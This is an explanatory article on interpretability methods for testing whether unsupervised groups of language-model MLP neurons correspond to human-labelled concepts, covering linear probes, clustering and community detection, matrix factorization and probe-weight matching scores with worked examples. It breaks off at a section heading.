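# Checking whether unsupervised neuron groups correspond to human concepts

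## What are neuron groups, concepts and concept classifiers?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. Developers design the training process but do not pick the weights, and they rarely know how a finished network gets from input to output. Interpretability researchers try to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can break a network into parts and then work out what each part does, or they can start from a list of concepts, such as "cooking" or "past tense", and look for parts that correspond to them.

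An algorithm sorts a network's neurons into groups without using labels. Separately, researchers train small classifiers to recognise concepts that people have named, then check whether any group corresponds to any concept. A group that responds strongly to text about cooking and weakly to everything else could reasonably be labelled "cooking".

A group's name matters because people could act on it. A safety team might monitor a group named "deception", or switch it off to edit the model, and a wrong name would mislead them in both cases. A similar approach already works for single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their apparent meaning and found these generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

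### What a neuron computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The model's layers update this vector in sequence, and researchers call it the residual stream. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), that works on each token's vector separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP.

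Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the textbook form of the block:

MLP(x) = f(x · W₁) · W₂

Here x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₁ belongs to one neuron, which has one activation per token. To compute the activation, the model multiplies x by that column entry by entry, adds up the products and applies f. With ReLU, x = (1, 2) and a column (3, −1), the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the activation is 1. With x = (1, 4), the sum is −1, so the activation is 0. The model then multiplies the activation by the neuron's row of W₂, a fixed output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream.

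Many recent models, Llama and Gemma among them, use a slightly more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smoothed version of ReLU. The neuron has two sets of input weights, and the "gate" weights control whether the rest gets through. If w_gate · x is 4 and w_in · x is −2, the activation is about −7.9. This is a strong response, and it is negative: the model subtracts the output vector instead of adding it.

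It is hard to define when a gated neuron "responds", because its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, which suits ReLU but misses the strong negative activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Averaging signed activations can also hide a response, because strong positives and strong negatives cancel.

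(Usage of the word varies. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply "neuron" to a single output dimension of any component, attention heads included, so counts of neurons in that literature are not always counts of MLP units.)

### Why researchers look at groups

Early work on image models found neurons that seemed to match recognisable things. Researchers then found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, and called them polysemantic. The most famous, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model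 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit Smolensky (1986) with the underlying idea that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with individual neurons.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if single neurons are the wrong unit, "perhaps groups or patterns of neurons are" the right one. A group could be clearer than its members. Suppose one neuron fires for cats and cars, and another for cats and violins. Neither identifies cats by itself, but when both fire at once, a cat is the most likely reason. Researchers now dispute how many neurons are polysemantic, as these two are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

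Another reason to look for groups is that several neurons may share one job, even if every neuron is perfectly clean. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly matter to the same predictions. One of the thousands of groups they found has six neurons, spread over six layers, that push the model towards words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top guess is "essential", with probability 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top guess is the ungrammatical "crucial", with probability 0.33. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, so a researcher testing them one at a time would probably have missed them all.

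### Concepts as labelling rules

Feldhus and Kopf describe a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. Their examples include words starting with "anti-" and legal terminology. A test requires a stricter definition, in which a concept is a rule that labels every input 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not.

Sajjad and colleagues annotate the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" in several ways. The rule "names a person" gives the eight words the labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the rule "has the suffix -s" gives them 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Some concepts don't apply to single words. For example, a word like "the" can't be labelled as being about cooking or not, so researchers label the whole passage and combine the neuron's activations over its words, for instance by averaging.

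The rule for what counts as an example of a concept has to be definite. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant review is about cooking, they are in effect testing two concepts under one name. Sharkey and colleagues say one of the main limits of the approach is that it can only find concepts that someone has thought of in advance and defined precisely enough to label good data.

### Linear probes

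A concept classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts the label from a network's activations. The usual kind is linear:

p(concept | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector h holds the activations at some layer, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. For example, if a layer has only two neurons, with w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, an input with activations (2, 1) gives z = w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Activations of (0, 1) give z = −1.5 and a probability of 0.18.

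To train a probe, researchers collect positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which do not. They run each example through the unchanged network and record h. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the true label. This average is near zero when the probe gives high probabilities to positives and low ones to negatives.

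High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a probe has learned the concept. One MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so a probe on that layer has 14,336 weights, and with a few hundred examples it can fit the labels using accidental patterns in the sample. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out examples. Sharkey and colleagues also call for test data that differ in kind from the training data, because a held-out set from the same source will contain the same accidental patterns. If every cooking passage comes from one recipe website, a probe can learn the website's house style and still do well on held-out pages from that site.

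If h contains the activations of MLP neurons, each weight in w belongs to one neuron, so a researcher can see directly how much weight the probe puts on a given group. If h is the residual stream, its entries are not neurons, so the researcher has to compare the probe with the group another way, such as by using the probe's predictions.

### Two descriptions of one network

We now have two descriptions of the same network, one made without labels and one made from them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an exact form for comparing them. For a fixed set of inputs, one list contains the neuron's activation on each input, and a second contains the concept's label on each input. A score is a function of the two lists. Nineteen existing methods fit this form, although they look quite different. For a neuron group, the researcher must first reduce the members'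 activations to one number per input.

When neuron groups and human concepts don't match, the grouping may be poor, the labels may be poor, or both may be fine and the network may divide things up differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. In such a model, a group that tracks fingers could match the concept "fish" well on ordinary photographs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a milder case from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of units, few of them active at once. For the human concept "starts with this letter", the autoencoder had learned something closer to "has this letter near the start", and held-out scores did not reveal the difference.

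### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling a neuron group "the cooking group" can mean that it responds to cooking, that it responds only to cooking, or that the model uses it when handling cooking, and each claim needs different evidence.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to distinguish responding to a concept from responding only to that concept. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on both dogs but also on the cat, which raises the question of what to name it.

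| Candidate name | Pictures of it on which the neuron fires | Firings that are pictures of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| cat | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| animal | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

The neuron responds to every dog, so someone who looked only at dog pictures would call it a dog neuron. The cat shows that this name is too narrow. Someone who looked only at the pictures that make it fire could call it an animal neuron, since all of them show animals, and would miss the three animals that leave it silent. Only "pet" survives both checks. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the middle column precision and the right-hand one recall, the reverse of the usual convention for a detector.)

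A table of this kind cannot establish that the model uses the neuron. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) points out that researchers train a probe separately from the network, so the probe can pick up information in the activations that does not affect the network's output. To test for an effect, researchers intervene on the neurons, most simply by setting their activations to zero (ablation), and see how the predictions change.

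Shilov and colleagues did this for the "an" group on 8,000 prompts ending in that article. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They also kept the six neurons, plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers. The median divergence was then only 0.053. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the group, although it hardly relied on it in stock phrases such as "to give you an example".

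There is also evidence of exclusiveness, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an". The tests covered only prompts where at least one member of the group already ranked among the most influential neurons, so the figure describes where the group is influential and does not rule out weaker responses elsewhere.

### The check in five steps

The numbers in this example are invented.

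1. Group the neurons. Researchers run 10,000 unlabelled passages through a network and record one layer's activations. A clustering algorithm puts together neurons that tend to fire on the same passages. One of the resulting groups has 20 neurons.
2. Choose the concepts. The researchers settle on cooking, football and law, and write a labelling rule for each.
3. Train the classifiers. For each concept they collect 500 passages that fit the rule and 500 that do not, train a linear probe on 600 of the 1,000 and test it on the other 400. The cooking probe gets 95% of its test passages right.
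4. Match. By a rule fixed beforehand, the group gets the concept whose probe places the largest share of its weight on those 20 neurons. Cooking wins.
5. Score. On fresh passages the group's mean activation is 3.0 for cooking and 0.5 for everything else, a selectivity ratio of 6.

A ratio of 6 does not prove that the group responds to cooking in particular, because many cooking passages are recipes, which consist largely of instructions such as "chop the onions". If the other passages contain few instructions, a group that responds to any kind of instruction could score just as well. Adding furniture-assembly manuals to the comparison would help distinguish a cooking group from an instruction group. Nobody in the example has switched the 20 neurons off either, so the network might write exactly the same recipes without them.

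## How are neurons grouped without labels?

Most grouping methods start from the activation matrix, a table of every neuron's activation on every input. It has one row per input and one column per neuron (some papers swap the two). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| recipe 1 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| recipe 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
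| match report 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| match report 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

An algorithm can group the columns, which are neurons, or the rows, which are inputs. Papers call both kinds of group "clusters". For example, when people or ChatGPT name clusters of word representations, they are naming sets of rows, which are words in context that the network represents similarly. Such a cluster does not pick out any particular neurons. This section covers methods that group columns, one of which also groups the rows at the same time.

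### Correlation and k-means

The simplest method groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. Neurons A and B have a correlation of 1, since B's activation is always ten times A's. C and D have a correlation of 0.83, and every other pair has a negative correlation. The obvious grouping is {A, B} and {C, D}, and someone who read the inputs would probably label these groups "cooking" and "football".

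K-means is a common way to find such groups automatically. The researcher picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm treats each neuron's column as a point and places k centres among the points. It assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until no neuron changes group. Hierarchical clustering instead starts with each neuron in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups, producing a tree that the researcher can cut at any level.

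The grouping depends on how the distance between neurons is measured. On the raw numbers above, A is 28.5 units from B but only 4.5 from C, so k-means with k = 2 leaves B by itself and puts A with the two football neurons. These groups reflect how strongly the neurons fire rather than when they fire. The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The squared distance between two neurons over M inputs is then exactly 2M(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so the closest neurons are the most correlated ones.

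Gated neurons complicate this because their activations can be negative. Two neurons that always fire on the same inputs but with opposite signs have a correlation near −1, and k-means will put them far apart. Squaring the correlations fixes that but can create false links. For example, neurons A and C never fire together, but their squared correlation is 0.44.

### Communities in a graph

Another approach turns the neurons into a graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge between two neurons has a weight that reflects how often they are active together. Community detection then looks for sets of nodes with unusually heavy edges among themselves. The standard score for a grouping is its modularity:

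Q = (1/2m) × Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m] × δ(i, j)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between neurons i and j, dᵢ is the total weight of neuron i's edges, and m is the total weight of all edges in the graph. The term δ(i, j) is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the expected weight between i and j if the graph were rewired at random while keeping each neuron's total edge weight. If a neuron is active alongside all the others, grouping it with any particular one therefore adds little to the score.

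Suppose six neurons form two triangles joined by a single edge, and all seven edges have weight 1. If each triangle is a group, six of the seven edges fall inside groups, while random rewiring would put half of them there, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one group gives Q = 0, and leaving every neuron on its own gives Q = −0.17. Popular algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden search for a high Q by moving nodes between groups one at a time, then repeating the process with each group treated as a single node.

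In large graphs, modularity can merge two small groups because of a single stray edge between them, since the expected weight between the groups shrinks as m grows. Shilov and colleagues, who were looking for small groups in Llama-3.1-8B, used Leiden with a different score, the Constant Potts Model. The standard form of this score replaces the expected weight with a constant, γ, so a group is worth keeping together only if the average edge weight inside it exceeds γ. Raising γ breaks the graph into smaller groups.

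They also built their graph from estimates of how much each neuron matters to the model's top prediction, rather than from raw activations. For each prompt, they calculated these estimates by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the top prediction and taking the absolute value. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair of neurons was kept for the same prompt.

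Raw counts would mostly link neurons that often make the list, so the counts were converted to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a count is above what chance would give. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were independent, they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 32, so 2,000 shared prompts would be far more than chance could explain. Two independent neurons that each make the list on 20% of prompts would share about 400,000, with a standard deviation of 620, so a count of 401,000 could easily be chance.

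The resulting groups passed the causal tests for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts, though a random baseline passed on 3%. An LLM sorted the groups from one setting of γ into eight classes of behaviour. It labelled 42.3% as completing common phrases, 19.5% as suppressing particular tokens, and only 9.0% as relating to topics such as football or abstract algebra. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate, but if they are roughly right, testing these groups against a list of topics would leave most of them unmatched.

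### Groups from connection weights

Some earlier work grouped neurons without running any inputs. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, drew edges between neurons in adjacent layers of image classifiers, weighting each edge by the absolute value of the connection weight. The score was the normalised cut (n-cut), which divides the edge weight leaving each group by the total edge weight of the group's neurons, then adds up the results. In the two-triangle graph, each triangle has one edge leaving and a total edge weight of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of edge weight that crosses a boundary, which here is one seventh.

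Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable, so Filan used an approximation called spectral clustering. The algorithm computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses their entries as each neuron's coordinates, and runs k-means on them.

With 12 groups, untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of the edge weight crossed boundaries. In one experiment, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits averaged 8.88, or 74%. Training had produced some structure, but the groups were still far from self-contained. Filan also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered again, to check whether a few large weights alone explained the structure. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

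Filan then compared groups with random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. More often than chance would predict, removing a group damaged the network more than removing a random set. It was also easier to find an image that activated a whole group at once than one that activated a whole random set. However, the groups did not seem to specialise in particular image classes. Most people would have tried to match groups to these classes first, so a group can matter to a network without corresponding to an obvious concept.

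This approach is harder to apply to language models because their MLP neurons connect to one another only through the residual stream.

### Overlapping groups from matrix factorization

K-means, Leiden and spectral clustering put each neuron in exactly one group, which is awkward if a neuron has several jobs. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, allow groups to overlap. They arrange the activations with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate this matrix as a product:

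A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, with a positive, negative or zero weight for every neuron. Each column of Y lists how much of each group is present in one token, and these amounts cannot be negative. For example, three neurons might form two groups with weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). A token with amounts 1 and 2 of these groups has the activations 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, −1) = (2, 3, −2). The second neuron belongs to both groups, so its activation of 3 adds 1 from the first and 2 from the second.

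The algorithm starts from random numbers and alternately adjusts Z and Y to reduce the squared error. It also keeps the largest few per cent of the weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero, so each group has a definite list of members. The researcher chooses the length of the list.

Shafran and colleagues applied this method to single layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 groups. The groups for weekdays shared a core of neurons, and each weekday also had neurons of its own. A method that puts each neuron in only one group could not have shown this overlap. When they factorized the groups again, fine-grained groups such as JavaScript and Python combined into a programming group.

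GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each group from the inputs that activated it most. More than 75% of the groups responded more strongly to new sentences written to fit the description than to neutral ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, and a minority of the groups failed it.

### Sorting neurons and inputs together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort the rows and columns of the activation matrix at once. Each of their K modules is a set of neurons paired with a set of inputs, and every neuron and every input belongs to exactly one module. They average the absolute value of each neuron's activation over the tokens of an input, and standardise each neuron across inputs. They then look for the partition that maximises

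L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activation of neurons on the inputs in their own module. B rewards modules of similar size. It is the harmonic mean of the modules' areas, where a module's area is its number of neurons times its number of inputs. With 100 neurons and 100 inputs, two modules of 50 by 50 give B = 2,500, while one of 99 by 99 and another of 1 by 1 give B ≈ 2. Without B, the search can end with one huge module and many tiny ones.

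The algorithm starts from a k-means grouping. It goes through the neurons one by one, moving each to the module that gives the highest L, and then does the same for the inputs. It repeats both passes until nothing moves. Because it chooses only the best single move at each step, it may not find the best partition overall.

Yu and colleagues ran this on three Qwen2.5 models, using 8,400 instructions spread evenly over seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They set aside 1,400 of these for testing. To check whether the modules carried any meaning, they reduced each instruction to K numbers, the average activation of each module, and trained a linear classifier to predict the category from them. Yu and colleagues compared the results with those from five standard clustering algorithms. These are the test accuracies for the 7B model with logistic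 regression:

| Number of modules | Best of the five other algorithms | Yu and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| 15 | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 79.9% | 81.8% |

Guessing would give 14%, so the modules contain a lot of information about the categories. The advantage over older algorithms is much smaller, about two to three percentage points once there are ten or more modules. None of the five comparison algorithms groups neurons at random, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy would come from averaging over any 15 groups. Keeping only instructions that fitted exactly one category also made the task easier.

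The balance score for ten modules in the 7B model implies about 50,000 neurons in each, so the six-neuron "an" group would be a tiny fraction of any module that contained it. Because B penalises small modules, the method could not have returned the group separately.

### Groups of learned features

Other researchers group the units of auxiliary networks. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups features from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a learned combination of the model's activations, so results about groups of features may not apply to groups of neurons, or vice versa.

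For each prompt, one method takes the five strongest features at every token in every layer. It links two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlate above 0.9, removes features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treats each remaining connected set as a group. Because a prompt has few tokens, two features that fire only on the word "China" in that prompt will correlate almost perfectly, even if they behave differently on other text. The links alone are therefore weak evidence of a shared concept.

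The interventions are more convincing. When the model was asked about China's capital, switching off the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made it answer "Abuja". Deng and colleagues report that such swaps between countries worked 96% of the time, and swaps between words to be translated 75% of the time. For verbs the figure was 48%, and attempts to switch the task to giving a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. This procedure also relied partly on labels, since the researchers wrote prompts about known countries and words and then looked for the corresponding groups.

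In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used the Leiden community-detection algorithm to group features from two small Gemma 3 models, based on a million tokens of general web text. The features came from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP block using units that are rarely active. Deng and Jin report that the groups have interpretable meanings.

### How much the choices matter

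Nobody knows the right number of groups in advance, and whether a "cooking" group appears at all may depend on the number chosen. When Yu and colleagues went from 10 modules to 20 in the 3B model, creative, formal and professional writing modules replaced a general writing module. They interpret this as a hierarchy inside the model, but their method does not build a tree, so the smaller modules need not nest inside the larger ones. For Shilov and colleagues, the groups from any single value of γ explained at most 5.7% of prompts, while the pooled groups from six values explained 10.3%.

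The algorithms can also produce different groups on different runs, because many of them start from random positions or visit nodes in a random order. To address this, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) runs Louvain 100 times on a graph whose nodes are modules of a model instead of neurons, counts how often each pair of nodes lands in the same community, and clusters the nodes by those counts. This accounts for randomness in the algorithm but not in the data. A researcher can test how much the groups depend on the data by grouping the neurons separately on two halves of the inputs and checking which groups appear in both. Shilov and colleagues found that their groups were sensitive to the data they used.

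Even a stable group may reflect something uninteresting. Neurons in one layer read the same residual stream, so they may correlate because they share a layer. Filan's random sets, drawn from the same layer, are a good control for this effect of depth. Neurons that are almost always active will also coincide with nearly every other neuron. Shilov and colleagues removed 17 neurons that ranked in the top five on more than a fifth of prompts.

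Token position is another likely source of misleading groups. When Yu and colleagues asked an LLM to describe five of their modules, it summarised one as "Short, Direct Queries". In the 3B model, the neurons of a similar module were concentrated in layers 1 and 2. Opening tokens contribute a large share of the average over a very short input, so this module might track prompt length or the start of the text rather than what the user wants. Comparing short and long prompts on the same subject would help to test this. Shilov and colleagues avoided mixing positions by looking only at the last token of each prompt, but they point out that this misses groups that work across several tokens, as when a model reads the numbers in "2+5=" before adding them.

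### Are single neurons already clear enough?

Grouping neurons would be less pressing if researchers could interpret them one at a time. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they mostly can. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% more had two related functions. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise because neurons come to detect related patterns during training, like one that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one function.

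Tigges and colleagues then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and passages about Utah would be a much better test of the description of a neuron that responds to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

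Findings from two other groups lend the neuron view some support. Arora and colleagues had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a model computes its answers. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

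*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity result holds at other scales. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that bigger models are sparser, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The post also notes that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens between experts before they reach the neurons.

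testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry, about which texts Goodfire had used. Neurons that look tidy on ordinary documents might not on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and unexpected behaviour is what safety researchers most want to explain. The same objection applies to neuron groups.

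The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. inneratom-ai counted how many neurons matter, but those neurons could still each have one clear meaning. It plans a separate study of the 90% claim. On the evidence so far, single neurons are considerably more readable than most researchers believed a few years ago. But nobody can read 286,000 of them for every token, so there is still good reason to group them even if Cammarata is entirely right.

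### Grouping by firing or by output

The dispute also exposed an ambiguity in what it means to understand a neuron, which can be described by the inputs that make it fire or by what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has one simple effect on the output.

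Two groupings of the same neurons can therefore differ without either being wrong. Grouping by correlated activations might put the John neuron with neurons for computer security or the Bible, depending on the texts. Grouping by output vectors would put it with other neurons that add "John", provided the researcher accounts for the sign. This neuron works through negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

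Shilov and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its estimated effect on the prediction, so a neuron that fires strongly but has no estimated effect scores zero. Because they took the absolute value, a neuron that promotes the predicted word and one that suppresses it can both score highly and may end up in the same group.

How neurons are grouped affects which labels a concept classifier needs. One group promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" is about to follow. Given "farmers often come together to help", the model's top prediction is "each", with probability 0.81. Without the group, the top prediction is "their". A classifier trained to recognise text that contains "each other" would label this prompt 0 because the phrase hasn't appeared yet, so the group would seem to respond to the wrong thing. Labelling each prompt by the words that come next would test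 the group fairly.

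## How is a concept classifier matched to a group of neurons?

A matching rule scores every pair of group and concept, then chooses pairs from the resulting table. Researchers have used several scores that measure different things, so the group that best matches a concept can depend on the score.

### The share of a probe's weight

The cooking example in the first section used the simplest score, the share of the probe's absolute weight that falls in the group:

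share(G) = Σ |wᵢ| over neurons in G ÷ Σ |wᵢ| over all neurons

Larger groups tend to collect more of the classifier's weight, so it makes sense to divide a group's share of the weight by its share of the neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a group of 300 with 40% of the weight has about 1.3 times the share expected from its size, while a group of 20 with 10% has five times.

This score takes little compute because the probe already exists. But a probe's weight on a neuron can be a poor indicator of how the neuron responds to the concept.

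### Two neurons with identical activations

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have the same activation, a, on every input, but belong to different groups. Together they contribute w₁a + w₂a = (w₁ + w₂)a to the probe's score, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If the best sum is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and even (3, −2) all give the same predictions on every possible input, so more data can't show which is right. But the weights (1, 0) match the concept to neuron 1's group, while (0, 1) match it to neuron 2's.

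In practice, the choice usually depends on regularization, a penalty that researchers add to the training loss to keep the weights small.

| Penalty | Resulting weights |
| --- | --- |
| L2, or ridge (sum of squared weights) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| L1, or lasso (sum of absolute weights) | any split with no negative weight, since all of them cost 1 |
| Elastic net (L1 and L2 together) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| None, with gradient descent starting from (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) |

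(The last row follows because both weights have the same gradient at every step, so the difference between them never changes.)

A clustering algorithm based on correlation would put exact duplicates in the same group, so the split does no harm. Groupings based on connection weights, or made one layer at a time, can put duplicates in different groups.

Exact duplicates are probably rare in real networks, but neurons that can stand in for one another are not hard to find. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of their six "an" neurons, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers removed. One neuron in layer 14 produced most of the group's effect on its own. Keeping only that neuron gave a mean KL divergence of 0.68 from the intact model's predictions, compared with 4.56 when they removed all six and 0.06 when they kept all six. But removing only that neuron left the divergence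 below 0.07, and keeping just two of the others gave about 0.2. These numbers measure effects on the model's output rather than probe weights, so the parallel is loose. Some groups have no such redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Scale

The probe's weights also depend on the size of each neuron's activations. If only one neuron detects a concept and its activations become ten times larger, the probe can use a weight one tenth the size, which makes the neuron's group seem less important.

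When two neurons carry exactly the same information, the bias runs the other way, and the neuron with larger activations gets more weight. Suppose neuron B's activation is always ten times neuron A's. The probe's weights must then satisfy w_A + 10w_B = 1. An L1 penalty puts all the weight on B, because a weight of 0.1 on B has the same effect as a weight of 1 on A. An L2 penalty gives B ten times A's weight, or 91% of the total.

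The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations before training the probe. Wilam (2026) shows in *Calibrated concept profiles* that standardising requires further choices. He measured how MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, respond to elements of the Python language such as the `for` loop. He took each neuron's mean activation where the word serves as a loop, subtracted its mean where the same word appears in another role, such as inside a comment, and divided by the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary code. A result of 2 means that using the word as a loop raises the neuron's mean activation by two of these standard deviations.

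A neuron's ordinary behaviour varies with the kind of token and its position in the prompt. Wilam therefore calculated a separate standard deviation for each token class in each fifth of the prompt, and found that he got different neurons when he used coarser divisions. Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates the responses of neurons that hardly vary, so he set a minimum standard deviation.

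### Weights that cancel noise

A probe can put a large weight on a neuron that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, if neuron 1 responds to both cooking and long passages, and neuron 2 responds only to long passages, a probe for cooking can put a large negative weight on neuron 2 to cancel out neuron 1's response to length.

| Passage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
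| short recipe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| long recipe | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| short match report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| long match report | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting neuron 2 removes the effect of length, so a probe with weights (1, −1) can separate the recipes perfectly. Neuron 2 gets half of the total absolute weight, even though its average activation is 0.5 on both recipes and match reports.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for linear models trained on brain recordings. Their remedy is to replace each weight with a measure of how the neuron varies with the probe's output:

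patternᵢ = Cov(hᵢ, w · h) ÷ Var(w · h)

In the example, this gives 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. It also gives two identical neurons the same value, no matter how the probe divides the weight between them. These patterns are therefore a much better basis for matching than the raw weights.

### Probes that see only one group

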